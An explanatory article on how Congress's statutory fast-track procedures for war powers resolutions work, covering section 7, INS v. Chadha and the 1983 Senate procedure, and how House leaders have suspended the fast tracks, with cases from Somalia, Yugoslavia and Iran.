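# Guaranteed votes on war powers: the fast-track procedures in Congress and how House leaders have suspended them

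## How the House and Senate decide what gets a vote

The War Powers Resolution is a United States law that limits how long a President can keep American forces in a conflict that Congress has not authorized. Congress enacted it in November 1973, in the wake of the Vietnam War and over President Nixon's veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), by the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, outlines its terms. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Sixty days after that report, or after the date when it was due, the President must end the operation unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the deadline by law, or cannot meet because of an attack on the country. The President can take another 30 days by certifying that the safety of the troops requires it while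 they withdraw. Congress can also direct the President to remove the forces at any time, and the law contains a fast track, with deadlines of days, for measures that do so. A 1983 amendment added another fast track, for the Senate only. (People often call the individual measures "war powers resolutions", which invites confusion with the law itself.)

These fast tracks are meant to let members of Congress get a vote that their chamber's leaders would rather not hold. House leaders have several times responded by having the House change its rules so that the fast track no longer applied, most plainly in 2018, over the war in Yemen. The same problem could also arise with laws that have nothing to do with war, such as one requiring Congress to ratify government decisions about artificial intelligence, which would depend on both chambers holding a vote under rules that each can change.

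### A bill with 335 cosponsors and no vote

A measure can have majority support and still not get a vote. The Major Richard Star Act would let more veterans with combat injuries collect both their full military retirement pay and their disability benefits. In the Congress of 2021–22, it had 335 cosponsors in a House of 435 voting members; ProPublica's *H.R.1282*, a page that tracks the bill, counts 205 Democrats and 130 Republicans among them. In the next Congress it had 326. According to MOAA, an association of military officers, it did not reach the House floor in either Congress. Democrats controlled the House in the first and Republicans in the second, so party alone does not explain the lack of a vote. The bill stalled because members could not agree on how to offset its cost of about $11 billion.

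Nobody voted the bill down. Its opponents did not need to.

### Who controls the House floor

When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees, on the advice of the House Parliamentarian. A committee can report the bill, meaning send it back to the full House with a recommendation, or take no action. Most bills never leave committee. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures* (2003) counts "the power to do nothing" among committees' most important powers.

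A reported bill goes onto a calendar, but the calendars hold far more bills than the House can take up. How a bill reaches the floor depends on whether it is privileged, meaning that members are entitled to bring it up without the leadership's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the House Floor* (2022) compares this status to a permanent "admission ticket". General spending bills and bills that the President has vetoed are privileged. Most other bills need another way to reach the floor.

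The most common way to bring a bill to the House floor is suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate, no floor amendments and passage by two-thirds of those voting. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the measures that became law in recent Congresses came up this way. The Star Act had more than enough cosponsors to reach two-thirds, but only the Speaker can allow a suspension motion. Unanimous consent is no easier, since one objection defeats a request and the Speaker generally considers only requests that both parties have cleared beforehand.

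The House normally considers major or disputed bills under a special rule, a House resolution written by the Committee on Rules that makes a named bill privileged and sets the terms for debating and amending it. The majority party holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats, and the Speaker nominates the members who fill them, subject to the party's approval. The Congressional Institute, which publishes a manual of House procedure, calls the committee "an arm of the Majority leadership". The full House must still adopt each special rule by majority vote. It almost always does, usually along party lines (Oleszek 2024, *Special Rules in the House of Representatives*).

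A special rule can also protect a bill from points of order. A point of order is a member's objection that a measure or motion breaks the rules, which the presiding officer decides or the chamber settles by a vote. For example, if a committee report has not been available for the required 72 hours, a member can object, and if the presiding officer agrees, the House cannot proceed with the bill until the problem is fixed. In practice, the Rules Committee usually waives such objections in advance. When the House took up a large energy bill in March 2023, the special rule waived every point of order against considering it. Importantly for war powers, Oleszek notes that a special rule can waive procedural requirements in statutes as well as those in the House's standing rules.

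Members who want a vote against the wishes of the committee and the leadership have one general remedy, called discharge, which takes a measure away from a committee that has not reported it. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) describes the process as difficult by design. The bill must first have sat in committee for 30 legislative days, roughly the days on which the House meets. A member then files a petition, and 218 members, a majority of the whole House, must sign it. Seven more legislative days must pass before a signer can announce a motion to discharge, and the Speaker must then schedule that motion within two legislative days. The House debates it for 20 minutes and votes. The House cannot consider a discharge motion during the last six days of a session.

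Members now often file discharge petitions on a special rule they have written themselves. This lets them set the terms of debate, and the petition remains valid even if the committee reports the bill.

Discharge petitions rarely succeeded until recently. At the end of 2022, the Congressional Research Service reported that none had reached 218 signatures for several years. Two did so in the Congress of 2023–24, and four in 2025 alone. Democrats started a petition for the Star Act in May 2026, and it received its 218th signature on September 15, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026). Every House Democrat had signed, but only a handful of Republicans had, though 130 Republicans had cosponsored the bill five years earlier. Signing a discharge petition is riskier for members than cosponsoring a bill because it means publicly defying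 their own leaders. The House then left for the midterm elections, which paused the count of legislative days for weeks. It passed the bill on November 12, according to Oliverio's *House passes bill to expand benefits for combat-injured veterans* (2026). The tally in Bureaucracy Times' *The Star Act Passes 392 to 18* (2026) suggests that the earlier inaction had little to do with members' views of the bill.

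Even 218 signatures on a petition do not bind the House. In 2025 a petition for a resolution to allow proxy voting in limited cases reached that number, but the House then adopted a different resolution that disposed of the proxy voting one.

### The Senate and its 60 votes

Senate leaders have less control over what comes up. Any senator may move to take up a bill on the calendar, although by custom senators leave such motions to the majority leader. Senators can also offer the text of a stalled bill as an amendment to another bill, even an unrelated one. Supporters of the Star Act tried this with the annual defense bill for 2026, but the final version left the text out.

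Debate is the harder obstacle. A motion to take up a bill in the Senate is normally open to debate, and ending that debate ordinarily takes cloture, which requires the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Without those votes, opponents can filibuster, delaying the motion and later the bill for as long as they like. Anderson (2026) notes in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that under these rules majority support in both chambers is often not enough, although the Constitution requires nothing more.

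Even 60 supporters may not be enough to get a bill a vote in the Senate. The Senate version of the Star Act had 74 cosponsors at the end of the 2023–24 Congress but had not left committee. Audacy, a radio company, later reported that Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had objected to the bill's cost and blocked two attempts in one week to move it toward a vote of the full Senate. Most measures reach the Senate floor by unanimous consent, and getting past a determined opponent takes floor time that the majority leader may want for something else.

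### Simple, concurrent and joint resolutions

Congress acts through bills and through three kinds of resolution. The kinds differ in who must agree and in what the result can do.

| Kind | Who must agree | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple resolution (H.Res. or S.Res.) | One chamber | Governs that chamber's own business; not law | A special rule |
| Concurrent resolution (H.Con.Res. or S.Con.Res.) | Both chambers | Generally held not to have the force of law | The congressional budget resolution |
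| Joint resolution (H.J.Res. or S.J.Res.) | Both chambers and the President, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Law, the same as a bill | The 2001 authorization of force against terrorism |

The 1973 War Powers Resolution requires the President to withdraw forces if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. But in 1983 the Supreme Court held, in the immigration case *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. Most lawyers think the 1973 provision does not meet this test. A joint resolution does, but the President whose operation it would end can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

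Of the three, only the simple resolution lets a House majority change how the House works without the agreement of the Senate or the President.

### What a statutory fast track contains

A fast track is a set of statutory procedures that lets one narrow class of measures bypass the obstacles just described. Congress usually creates one when it gives the executive branch a power and wants a timely chance to approve or reject its use. Trade agreements and military base closures are well-known examples.

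The 2003 Congressional Research Service account describes the parts of an effective fast track. The committee must act on the measure by a deadline. If it doesn't, either it loses the measure automatically or any member can make a privileged motion to discharge the committee, with little or no debate. The measure is then privileged, so members can call it up even if the leadership has not scheduled it. Tight limits on debate, usually with a ban on amendments, stop opponents from blocking the measure by prolonging debate, which matters most in the Senate. A matching measure from the other chamber also gets prompt treatment.

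A fast-track procedure can fail if any one part is missing. In 1997–98 the House and Senate committees in charge of trade reported bills with fast tracks for several kinds of measure. For bills to carry out trade agreements, the procedure was complete, including a required vote on passage within 15 days of session after the committee reported the bill or had it taken away. For certain related resolutions, the same bills limited debate and barred amendments, but the procedure began only if the committee chose to report the resolution, so a committee could still block one it disliked. The Congressional Research Service thought it very likely that the committees had left this gap on purpose.

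Even a complete fast track does not guarantee that a measure passes, or that members vote directly on its merits. Often a member can force only a vote on whether to take up the measure, and the chamber can vote no. Sponsors usually still value that vote, because members who go on record against considering a resolution to end a war cannot easily present their vote as a scheduling decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025), the 1973 procedures give members a vote on a measure "or more often in relation to" it. Those procedures also consist mostly of deadlines and leave much of the floor procedure open, which is one reason both chambers have so often used other arrangements for war powers measures.

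### Each chamber makes its own rules

Article I, section 5 of the Constitution lets each house of Congress "determine the Rules of its Proceedings". A fast track governs how a chamber conducts its business, so it works as a rule of that chamber even though it is written into a statute. Courts are no more willing to enforce it than an ordinary House or Senate rule, and the chamber can change it without the agreement of the other chamber or the President.

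The House's manual, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, describes statutory fast tracks as "technically" rules of the House. It adds that the Rules Committee may report a resolution varying them, because the House can change its rules at any time. Drafters often acknowledge this power in the statute itself. Congress wrote the fast track in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, for example, "with full recognition of the constitutional right of either House to change the rules".

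Congress puts such procedures in statutes mostly because they belong with the rest of the law. The same act that requires the President to report or to stop an action also sets out what Congress does next.

The House can set a fast track aside more easily than the Senate can. It needs only a special rule, which passes by simple majority. The Senate usually does so by unanimous consent, so a single senator who wants the vote can object. The House has also used this power on matters other than war. In June 2021, under a Democratic majority, it changed how the statutory procedures applied to any measure on the national emergency that President Trump had declared in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

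Suspending a fast track takes a majority vote of the House, so one can defend the practice as majority rule. That defense would be stronger if members voted on the suspension by itself. A single special rule can cover several matters, so the clause suspending a fast track may be part of a rule meant mainly to bring up a different bill that the majority party wants to pass. A member who would have voted to end a military operation can then vote for the rule out of party loyalty, and the House never votes on the operation.

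## The 1973 route: section 7 of the War Powers Resolution

In the House, the fast track for ending a military operation is section 7 of the War Powers Resolution, which sets out how each chamber handles a concurrent resolution under section 5(c). Section 5(c) requires the President to remove American forces fighting abroad without a declaration of war or specific statutory authorization if Congress so directs by concurrent resolution. Congress has left both provisions in place despite the doubts *INS v. Chadha* raised about section 5(c).

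A member can introduce a section 7 resolution at any time during hostilities, whether or not the president has reported them to Congress. The law's better-known 60-day limit is harder to invoke because it normally runs from a report that forces have entered hostilities or are about to, and presidents avoid sending that kind of report. Of the 160 war powers reports they submitted between 1975 and March 2015, only one cited the provision that starts the 60 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015). It concerned the recapture of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, and the operation was over by the time President Ford reported it. The 60 days also start if such a report was due and never came, but then someone has to establish that it was due.

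### The timetable

Under section 7, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a concurrent resolution goes to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs or the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee must report "one such concurrent resolution", with its recommendations, within 15 calendar days. The resolution then becomes the chamber's "pending business", and the chamber must vote on it within three calendar days. If it passes, the other chamber's committee has 15 days to report it, and that chamber then has three days to vote.

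If the two chambers pass different versions, they must "promptly" appoint conferees, the members who negotiate a single text. The conferees have six calendar days to file a report, and both chambers must vote on it within the next six days. Conferees who cannot agree within 48 hours must report that they disagree.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in the first chamber reports | 15 days | 15 |
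| First chamber votes | 3 days | 18 |
| Committee in the second chamber reports | 15 days | 33 |
| Second chamber votes | 3 days | 36 |
| Chambers appoint conferees, if the texts differ | "Promptly" | No fixed day |
| Conferees file their report | 6 days | 42, plus the time taken to appoint them |
| Both chambers vote on the report | 6 days | 48, plus the same time |

If the second chamber passes the first chamber's text unchanged, Congress finishes by day 36. These are calendar days, so weekends count, though the House now leaves out its "district work periods", when members are away from Washington. Even so, 18 days is shorter than the wait before members can file an ordinary discharge petition.

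The committee cannot decline to act, but it can propose amendments or recommend that the chamber reject the resolution. Because it has to report only "one such" resolution, it can also choose among rival versions.

### What the statute leaves open

Section 7 does not specify how a resolution becomes pending business, whether members can amend it, or how long debate lasts. It also sets no consequence for a missed deadline, so under the text alone a committee could keep the resolution past day 15. The Congressional Research Service describes how each chamber has dealt with this.

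In the House, once the 15 days have passed, any member can make a privileged motion to discharge the committee. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes, split between the member who made it and an opponent, and then votes. The motion passes with a majority of those voting and does not require a petition with 218 signatures. Since 2019, the House has also confirmed at the start of each Congress that opponents cannot move to table the motion, which would kill it without a direct vote. Once the committee has reported the resolution or been discharged, a member can make a separate privileged motion to take up the resolution. Opponents therefore have up to two chances to stop the resolution before the House votes on it, but they must win a floor vote each time.

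In the Senate, the resolution automatically leaves the committee and becomes pending when the committee's time runs out. The Senate reads the three-day limit as 72 hours, whether or not senators spend them debating the measure.

The Senate has few precedents, however. Its only precedent for automatic discharge dates from November 1987 and involved a measure to authorize force in the Persian Gulf, which came under a different section of the law. Even then, senators agreed by unanimous consent that the measure would not become pending automatically. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service still thought it unclear whether the Senate gave concurrent resolutions fast-track treatment. Senators had introduced only one such resolution in 30 years, because the 1983 procedure gave them a fast track for measures that can become law. The Senate first adopted a resolution under section 5(c) in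 2026, on Iran.

Debate in the House is the least settled part of the procedure. The statute divides debate time equally between supporters and opponents in the Senate but has no such provision for the House. In April 1999 David Dreier, the Republican chairman of the Rules Committee, told members that taking up a resolution on the statute's terms alone would mean no general debate and an "open but clearly unfocused amendment process" (Congressional Record, 1999). *"Fast-Track" Under the War Powers Resolution* (2010), a guide for members by the House Rules Committee Republicans, instead predicted that debate would follow the House's ordinary one-hour rule, alternating among members until the House voted to end it or the three days ran out. It notes that the House had never had to decide the question.

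Section 7 also does not require either chamber to take the several formal steps needed before conferees can meet. The chambers might instead send amendments back and forth, but the statute sets no deadlines for that. A majority in one chamber could therefore avoid a final vote by passing a slightly different text and then taking no further action.

### "Otherwise determine by the yeas and nays"

The committee must report within 15 days "unless such House shall otherwise determine by the yeas and nays". The same exception applies to the three-day limit for a floor vote and to the deadlines in the second chamber, but not to the deadlines for a conference.

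Taking the yeas and nays means holding a roll call that records how each member voted. Read narrowly, the exception only lets a chamber set a different deadline for the resolution in front of it, but "otherwise determine" could also include a decision not to vote on the resolution at all. The choice of reading makes little legal difference, because either chamber can change its own rules anyway. The exception does, however, require members who want to put off a vote on a war to do so on the record.

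The House has not always met that condition. In November 1993 it extended the time for considering a resolution on Somalia by one day, and in March 1998 it postponed one on Bosnia to a fixed date. It did both by unanimous consent, without a roll call, according to *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, a chapter of the House manual. This did little harm, since any supporter of the resolution could have objected. But both cases show that the House treats a roll-call vote as only one of several ways to change the timetable. The Republican guide of 2010 lists the others: a special rule, a motion to suspend the rules, or unanimous consent. Of these, only a special rule lets a simple majority change the terms over a member's objection.

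### The fast track for authorizing a war

Section 6 of the same law covers bills and joint resolutions that authorize the use of force. Its deadlines are counted back from the end of the 60-day limit. If the President's report arrives on day 0, members must introduce the measure by day 30, and the committee must report it by day 36. The first chamber must then vote within three days. The second chamber's committee has until day 46, and that chamber also has three days to vote. Any conference report is due by day 56, with the final votes by day 60. Depending on when a member introduces the measure, the first committee could have between six and 36 days to consider it.

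Congress has never fully used this procedure. It came closest in 1983, when it authorized American Marines to stay in Lebanon for 18 months. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 account calls that resolution the first legislation handled under the law's expedited procedures, but the House replaced the statutory terms with a special rule. Congressional leaders agreed on a compromise with President Reagan on September 20, and both chambers passed it by September 29, well ahead of any deadline. In 2001 both chambers took up the authorization of force against terrorism by unanimous consent. In 2002 the House debated the Iraq war under a special rule that allowed 17 hours of general debate and two amendments.

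Part of the reason is that the report is missing, so members can dispute when day 0 was. Politics probably matters more. An authorization usually reaches the floor because the President or the leadership wants it there, so its supporters have little use for a procedure designed to overcome the leadership. Members trying to end an operation usually lack that support, so they have more use for such a procedure.

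### Somalia, 1993

The first resolution to pass the House under section 5(c) concerned Somalia. Benjamin Gilman, a New York Republican, introduced it in the Democratic-controlled House on October 22, 1993, less than three weeks after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu. It directed President Clinton to remove American forces by January 31, 1994.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee met on the resolution on November 3, according to its record of the session, *Withdrawal of U.S. Forces from Somalia* (1994), so it acted within its 15 days. It moved the withdrawal date to March 31, which Clinton had already accepted. The committee acknowledged "genuine constitutionality questions" about section 5(c) but followed section 7, reasoning that neither individual members nor committees should decide on their own whether a law is constitutional. Gilman and Speaker Thomas Foley said the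 resolution would not bind the President, even though it "directs" him to act.

The House then voted 390–8 to adopt a special rule for the debate, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 548*. The rule also suspended section 7 for the rest of the year, which in practice meant about two weeks of session. On November 9 the House approved two amendments. The roll-call database Voteview lists the first vote as 224–203 (*103rd Congress > House > Vote 539*) and the second as 226–201. The adopted text kept the March 31 date but allowed a later one if the President asked for it and Congress agreed. It also let him leave behind enough troops to protect American diplomats and citizens, along with noncombat advisers to the United Nations commander.

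The resolution went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on November 10 and advanced no further. On November 11, Clinton signed a defense spending law that contained the same withdrawal date. That law also authorized the operation until then, so the resolution arguably no longer qualified for the fast track, which applies only when Congress has not authorized the use of force.

It is hard to credit section 7 with the withdrawal, because Clinton had accepted the date before the House voted. But it gave Gilman a floor debate within three weeks, in a House controlled by the other party, on an operation ordered by that party's President.

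### Yugoslavia, 1999

Tom Campbell, a California Republican, pushed the procedure further. In March 1999 the United States and its NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Congress had not authorized the operation. On April 12 Campbell introduced *H. Con. Res. 82* (1999), which directed the President to remove American forces from the operation. He also introduced a joint resolution, H.J.Res. 44, to declare war. Campbell favored withdrawal but offered both measures because he thought the Constitution required Congress to choose. Each could use a fast track, the withdrawal resolution under section 7 and the declaration of war under section 6.

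The committee, by then called International Relations, recommended against both resolutions, by 30 votes to 19 on the withdrawal and unanimously on the declaration of war. It reported them on April 27, exactly 15 days after Campbell had introduced the withdrawal resolution. Under the 2010 guide's method, which counts the day of introduction as day 1, the report would have been a day late. Both resolutions were due to become the pending business of the House the next day.

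According to CNN's *Congressional Votes on Kosovo War* (1999), leaders of both parties wanted to table Campbell's resolutions, but no such motion came to a vote. Instead, the Rules Committee produced a special rule that gave each resolution an hour of debate and barred amendments. The rule also added two measures that Campbell had not asked for: a bill to block money for ground troops unless Congress authorized them, and a Senate resolution authorizing the air campaign.

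Democrats complained that debating four conflicting measures for an hour each made the House look frivolous. Tom Lantos of California recalled 16 hours of debate on a single resolution before the 1991 Gulf War. Peter DeFazio of Oregon said that an hour came to 13 seconds per member.

The last clause of the rule drew the sharpest objections. It said that sections 6 and 7 would not apply to any measure on Yugoslavia for the rest of that Congress, which ran until January 2001. Dreier argued that members could still introduce resolutions, which would go through the standard procedures, and that Democrats had done the same thing over Somalia. According to the Congressional Record, Martin Frost, a Texas Democrat, replied by quoting what Campbell had told the Rules Committee, that privileged status "is everything". Without it, a resolution would need the consent of the same leaders who had not wanted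 this debate. Joe Moakley of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the Somalia clause had lasted two weeks and covered only resolutions to withdraw. This one would last about 20 months and would also cover declarations of war and authorizations, however the fighting developed.

Moakley had the stronger argument, and some Republicans agreed with him. Campbell, John Linder of Georgia, who sat on the Rules Committee, and Ron Paul of Texas all objected to the clause, and Paul said he could not support the rule as written. Before the vote, Dreier gave way and moved to strike the clause himself. The House agreed without a roll call and then adopted the rule, 213–210. Campbell, Linder and Paul all voted for the rule, which would have failed if any two of them had voted no.

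The House then voted on the war four times in one day:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Bar funds for ground troops unless Congress authorizes them (H.R. 1569) | Passed, 249–180 |
| Direct the President to withdraw (H.Con.Res. 82) | Failed, 139–290 |
| Declare war (H.J.Res. 44) | Failed, 2–427 |
| Authorize the air campaign (S.Con.Res. 21) | Failed on a tie, 213–213 |

The names printed in the Congressional Record show that the withdrawal vote did not follow party lines, although the vote on the special rule a few hours earlier had done so almost perfectly. Tom DeLay, the Republican whip, spoke and voted for withdrawal. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, voted against it, as did most Democrats.

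The House's votes that day set no clear policy. Members declined to end the war, declare it or authorize it, and the bombing continued. Campbell later sued to make the President comply with the War Powers Resolution, and lost. Still, about five weeks after the war began, members had voted directly on whether to continue it, because one member without a leadership post or committee chairmanship had insisted. "I am an average Member of the Congress," Campbell told the House, adding that he knew of no other statute that gave someone in his position the right to make colleagues vote on the record about a war.

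### Why the House rarely follows the statute to the letter

Gilman and Campbell both used section 7 to get resolutions to the floor, but the House then debated them under other terms, as it normally does. According to the Republican guide of 2010, every House debate on such a resolution up to then had followed a special rule or a unanimous consent agreement. On Bosnia in 1998, members agreed to two hours of debate with no amendments, and the resolution failed. In June 2015 the House agreed by unanimous consent that the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee or his designee could call up another resolution at any time, again with two hours of debate. In January 2020 the House took up a resolution on Iran under a special rule.

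Sponsors have good reasons to accept such terms. If a member relies on the statute alone, the House may vote down a procedural motion and never reach the resolution. If the House does reach it, the debate follows untested rules, and opponents may be able to amend the text until it no longer does what the sponsor wanted. An agreement provides a date, a fixed amount of time for debate, and a vote on the sponsor's text or the committee's version of it.

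Leaders benefit too, because they can choose the day within limits, keep amendments off the floor and avoid losing up to three days to an open-ended debate. Under a special rule they can also add alternatives, as they did in 1999, so that members who dislike the sponsor's resolution have something else to vote for.

The statute still matters in these negotiations because it determines what happens if they fail. A leader who offers the sponsor nothing can expect a privileged motion on day 16. In 1999, DeFazio said the House was debating Yugoslavia only because the War Powers Resolution and its expedited procedures required it to. He was attacking the leadership, but the evidence supports him. The leaders had wanted to set the resolutions aside, and they scheduled the debate for the day the resolutions would have become pending anyway.

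Members have gained mostly votes this way. According to the Congressional Research Service, members have introduced resolutions under section 5(c) in every Congress for the past 30 years, and the Foreign Affairs Committee seldom acts on them. By June 2025 the House had passed three, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and the Senate had passed none. A sponsor who expects to lose may still want the roll call, and an administration may notice when 139 members vote to end its war.

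This bargaining depends on the sponsor being able to refuse a bad offer and go to the floor anyway. If the clause that Dreier struck in 1999 had stayed in the rule, the next member with a resolution on Yugoslavia would have had to ask the leadership for a vote with nothing to offer in return.

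## The 1983 route: joint resolutions with a fast track only in the Senate

Section 7 gives House members a vote, but on a kind of measure that most lawyers think a President can lawfully ignore. They base that view on a deportation case that the Supreme Court decided ten years after Congress enacted the War Powers Resolution. Within five months of the ruling, Congress created another fast track for measures that can become law, but it applies only in the Senate.

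### A deportation case

The Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) was about deportation, not war. Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974, partly because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law required a report to Congress on each suspension, and either chamber could then cancel the suspension by passing a resolution.

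In December 1975, three days before its deadline, the House did so. Representative Eilberg, a subcommittee chairman, brought up a resolution against six of the 340 people whose cases his committee had reviewed, including Chadha. Members had no printed copy. The House passed the resolution without debate or a recorded vote, and it never went to the Senate or the President.

Lawyers call this device a legislative veto. Congress gives the executive branch a power and keeps the right to undo particular uses of it without passing a new law. Seven of the nine justices ruled for Chadha, and six of them signed Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion. Burger concluded that the House's action was legislative in its "character and effect" because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Without it, Chadha would have stayed in the country. Such a change has to pass both chambers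 and go to the President.

Burger acknowledged a few exceptions in the Constitution's text, such as the Senate's power to approve treaties, and refused to infer others. Each chamber can also act alone on its internal business, but he noted that this lets Congress bind only itself.

Burger's opinion left Congress other means of control, including requiring reports and putting time limits on the powers it grants. In a footnote, he cited James Madison's prediction at the Constitutional Convention that legislators would limit how long doubtful laws lasted, so that they would expire unless renewed. A power that expires unless Congress enacts an extension therefore does not raise the problem that invalidated the House's resolution on Chadha.

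### Why the ruling seems to reach section 5(c)

Section 5(c) requires both chambers to act, whereas in *Chadha* the House had acted alone. That difference gives section 5(c) only limited protection, because a concurrent resolution still never goes to the President. The Court confirmed this two weeks after *Chadha*, when it affirmed a lower court's decision striking down a two-chamber veto in another law, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 account of the War Powers Resolution.

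Burger's test also poses a problem for section 5(c), because a resolution under that section seems to change the duties of someone outside Congress. Once Congress adopted it, even a President who believed he had the authority to continue an operation would have a legal duty to end it.

The justices who did not join Burger's opinion read it just as broadly. Lewis Powell wrote that it "apparently will invalidate every use of the legislative veto". Byron White, in dissent, counted nearly 200 statutory provisions that the ruling would invalidate and discussed section 5(c) as one of the important ones.

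Nixon objected to the provision in his 1973 veto message, a decade before the ruling. In 1979 the Justice Department noted that the Carter administration had seen a constitutional problem only in the law's use of concurrent resolutions, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*. After *Chadha*, the Reagan administration believed it had won the argument. Heer's *The House Voted to End the Iran War* quotes an unsigned memo from the time that lists the war powers law as a prominent example of what the Court had ruled against.

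Even if section 5(c) is invalid, most analysts think the rest of the War Powers Resolution would survive, because a clause in the law preserves the remainder if a court strikes down one part. In June 1995, the House voted 217 to 201 against an amendment to repeal the law's central features.

### The case for section 5(c)

The defense of section 5(c) starts with Powell's opinion. He agreed that Chadha should win, but for a narrower reason. He thought the House had acted like a court by deciding whether six specific people met a legal standard, without giving them the protections a court would. He wanted to leave other legislative vetoes for later cases. In a footnote that mentions the War Powers Resolution by name, he wrote that a veto's validity "may well turn on the particular context in which it is exercised". No other justice joined his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

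Michael Glennon, a law professor who worked for the Senate's negotiators on the 1973 law, distinguishes the War Powers Resolution from the statute in *Chadha* in Just Security's *The Court Gutted Congress's War Power. It's Time to Give It Back*. In *Chadha*, Congress had given the Attorney General a power and then tried to take part of it back. The War Powers Resolution, however, states that it grants the President no authority he would not have had without it. Glennon therefore argues that a resolution under section 5(c) asserts Congress's own constitutional power over war against a competing claim by the President.

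Demand Progress, an advocacy group that has urged Congress to enforce its 2026 resolution on Iran, makes a similar argument in a memo to reporters, *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*. According to the memo, members of Congress knew in 1973 that the legal force of concurrent resolutions was uncertain, but chose one anyway on the theory that it would enforce limits the Constitution already placed on the President. Lester Wolff, a cosponsor of the House bill, told colleagues that "the Constitution is binding and the president is bound by the Constitution".

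This argument does not establish as much as its supporters need. If the Constitution already forbids an operation, the resolution creates no new duty, and Demand Progress accepts that the President's obligation does not come from section 5(c). The resolution may therefore fall outside Burger's test. But the President will usually deny that the Constitution forbids the operation, and a court would then have to decide that question whether or not Congress had adopted a resolution. If the resolution does create a duty, it seems to need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto.

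It is also unclear whether Congress can avoid the requirement by using one of its own powers. In *Chadha*, Burger described the House as claiming to act under Congress's constitutional power over naturalization, which appears in the same section of Article I as the power to declare war.

Glennon also argues that a later resolution under section 5(c) draws its force from a properly enacted statute, because the law containing that section went before President Nixon, who vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto. But the immigration law was also properly enacted, and Burger held that legislation cannot amend the Constitution's procedure for making law.

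Glennon also points out that since 2014 the Court has given great weight to long-standing practice between Congress and the President, and that Presidents signed nearly all of the roughly 200 legislative veto provisions. This is a serious objection to *Chadha*, but it gives section 5(c) weaker support. In White's own history of the device, Presidents mostly accepted vetoes by one or both chambers until Nixon rejected the War Powers Resolution.

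His most persuasive argument is that a simple majority of each chamber can authorize a war, but without section 5(c) it takes two-thirds of each to end one that the President started alone and wants to continue. Even writers who doubt that section 5(c) would survive in court find this perverse, and Just Security's article on the Iran war calls it "a complete inversion of the constitutional framework". It is a good reason for the Supreme Court to narrow *Chadha*, but Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* considers that unlikely in the near term.

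Demand Progress is right, however, that no court has ever ruled on section 5(c). Calling a resolution under it "non-binding" is a well-founded prediction, though news reports often present it as settled law. Courts may not test that prediction for a long time, since judges tend to avoid war powers disputes. In 1982 a federal judge dismissed a suit by members of Congress over American military advisers in El Salvador, ruling that Congress had to decide whether the advisers faced hostilities. According to *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026), the Iranian American group NIAC Action sued over the Iran war in September 2026, but relied on the constitutional clause that lets Congress declare war. A judge could decide that case without ruling on section 5(c).

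### How the Senate got a fast track and the House did not

The Senate tried to fix the law within four months of *Chadha*. On October 20, 1983, it voted to replace the concurrent resolution in section 5(c) with a joint resolution that would follow the timetable in section 7. Because section 7 applies in both chambers, House members would have gained a fast track for a measure that can become law. The Senate's text also limited debate on overriding a veto to 10 hours in each chamber.

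Clement Zablocki, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reportedly opposed the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 account of the expedited procedures. With the change, Congress would have given up its only way to direct a withdrawal without the President's agreement, before any court had considered whether that method was valid.

House and Senate negotiators then wrote language that had appeared in neither chamber's bill. They put a separate provision, section 1013, into the *Department of State Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1984 and 1985* (1983), which became law on November 22, and did not amend the War Powers Resolution. Section 7 of that resolution stayed in force for concurrent resolutions, while section 1013 gave joint resolutions and bills a procedure taken from a 1976 law on arms exports.

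Anderson describes this as a compromise and attributes the Senate-only fast track to the Senate's greater interest in reform. If so, House members lost the most from their own chamber's reluctance. The Senate had offered them a guaranteed way to get a vote on a binding measure, but the final law left it out.

The fast track applies only in the Senate because the procedure that the provision borrows governs only what the Senate does. The provision, printed in the U.S. Code as *Expedited procedures for certain joint resolutions and bills* (2019), covers any qualifying measure "introduced in either House", but a joint resolution that starts in the House can use the fast track only after the House has passed it and sent it to the Senate.

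### The 1983 procedure, step by step

As under section 7, the joint resolution must direct a withdrawal from unauthorized hostilities. Senators can introduce it at any time while the hostilities continue, and it goes to the Foreign Relations Committee. *Public Law 94-329* (U.S. Congress, 1976) sets out most of the later steps.

The committee has 10 calendar days to report the measure. Days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days do not count, but both chambers now hold brief formal sessions to avoid such adjournments, so the wait is usually 10 days.

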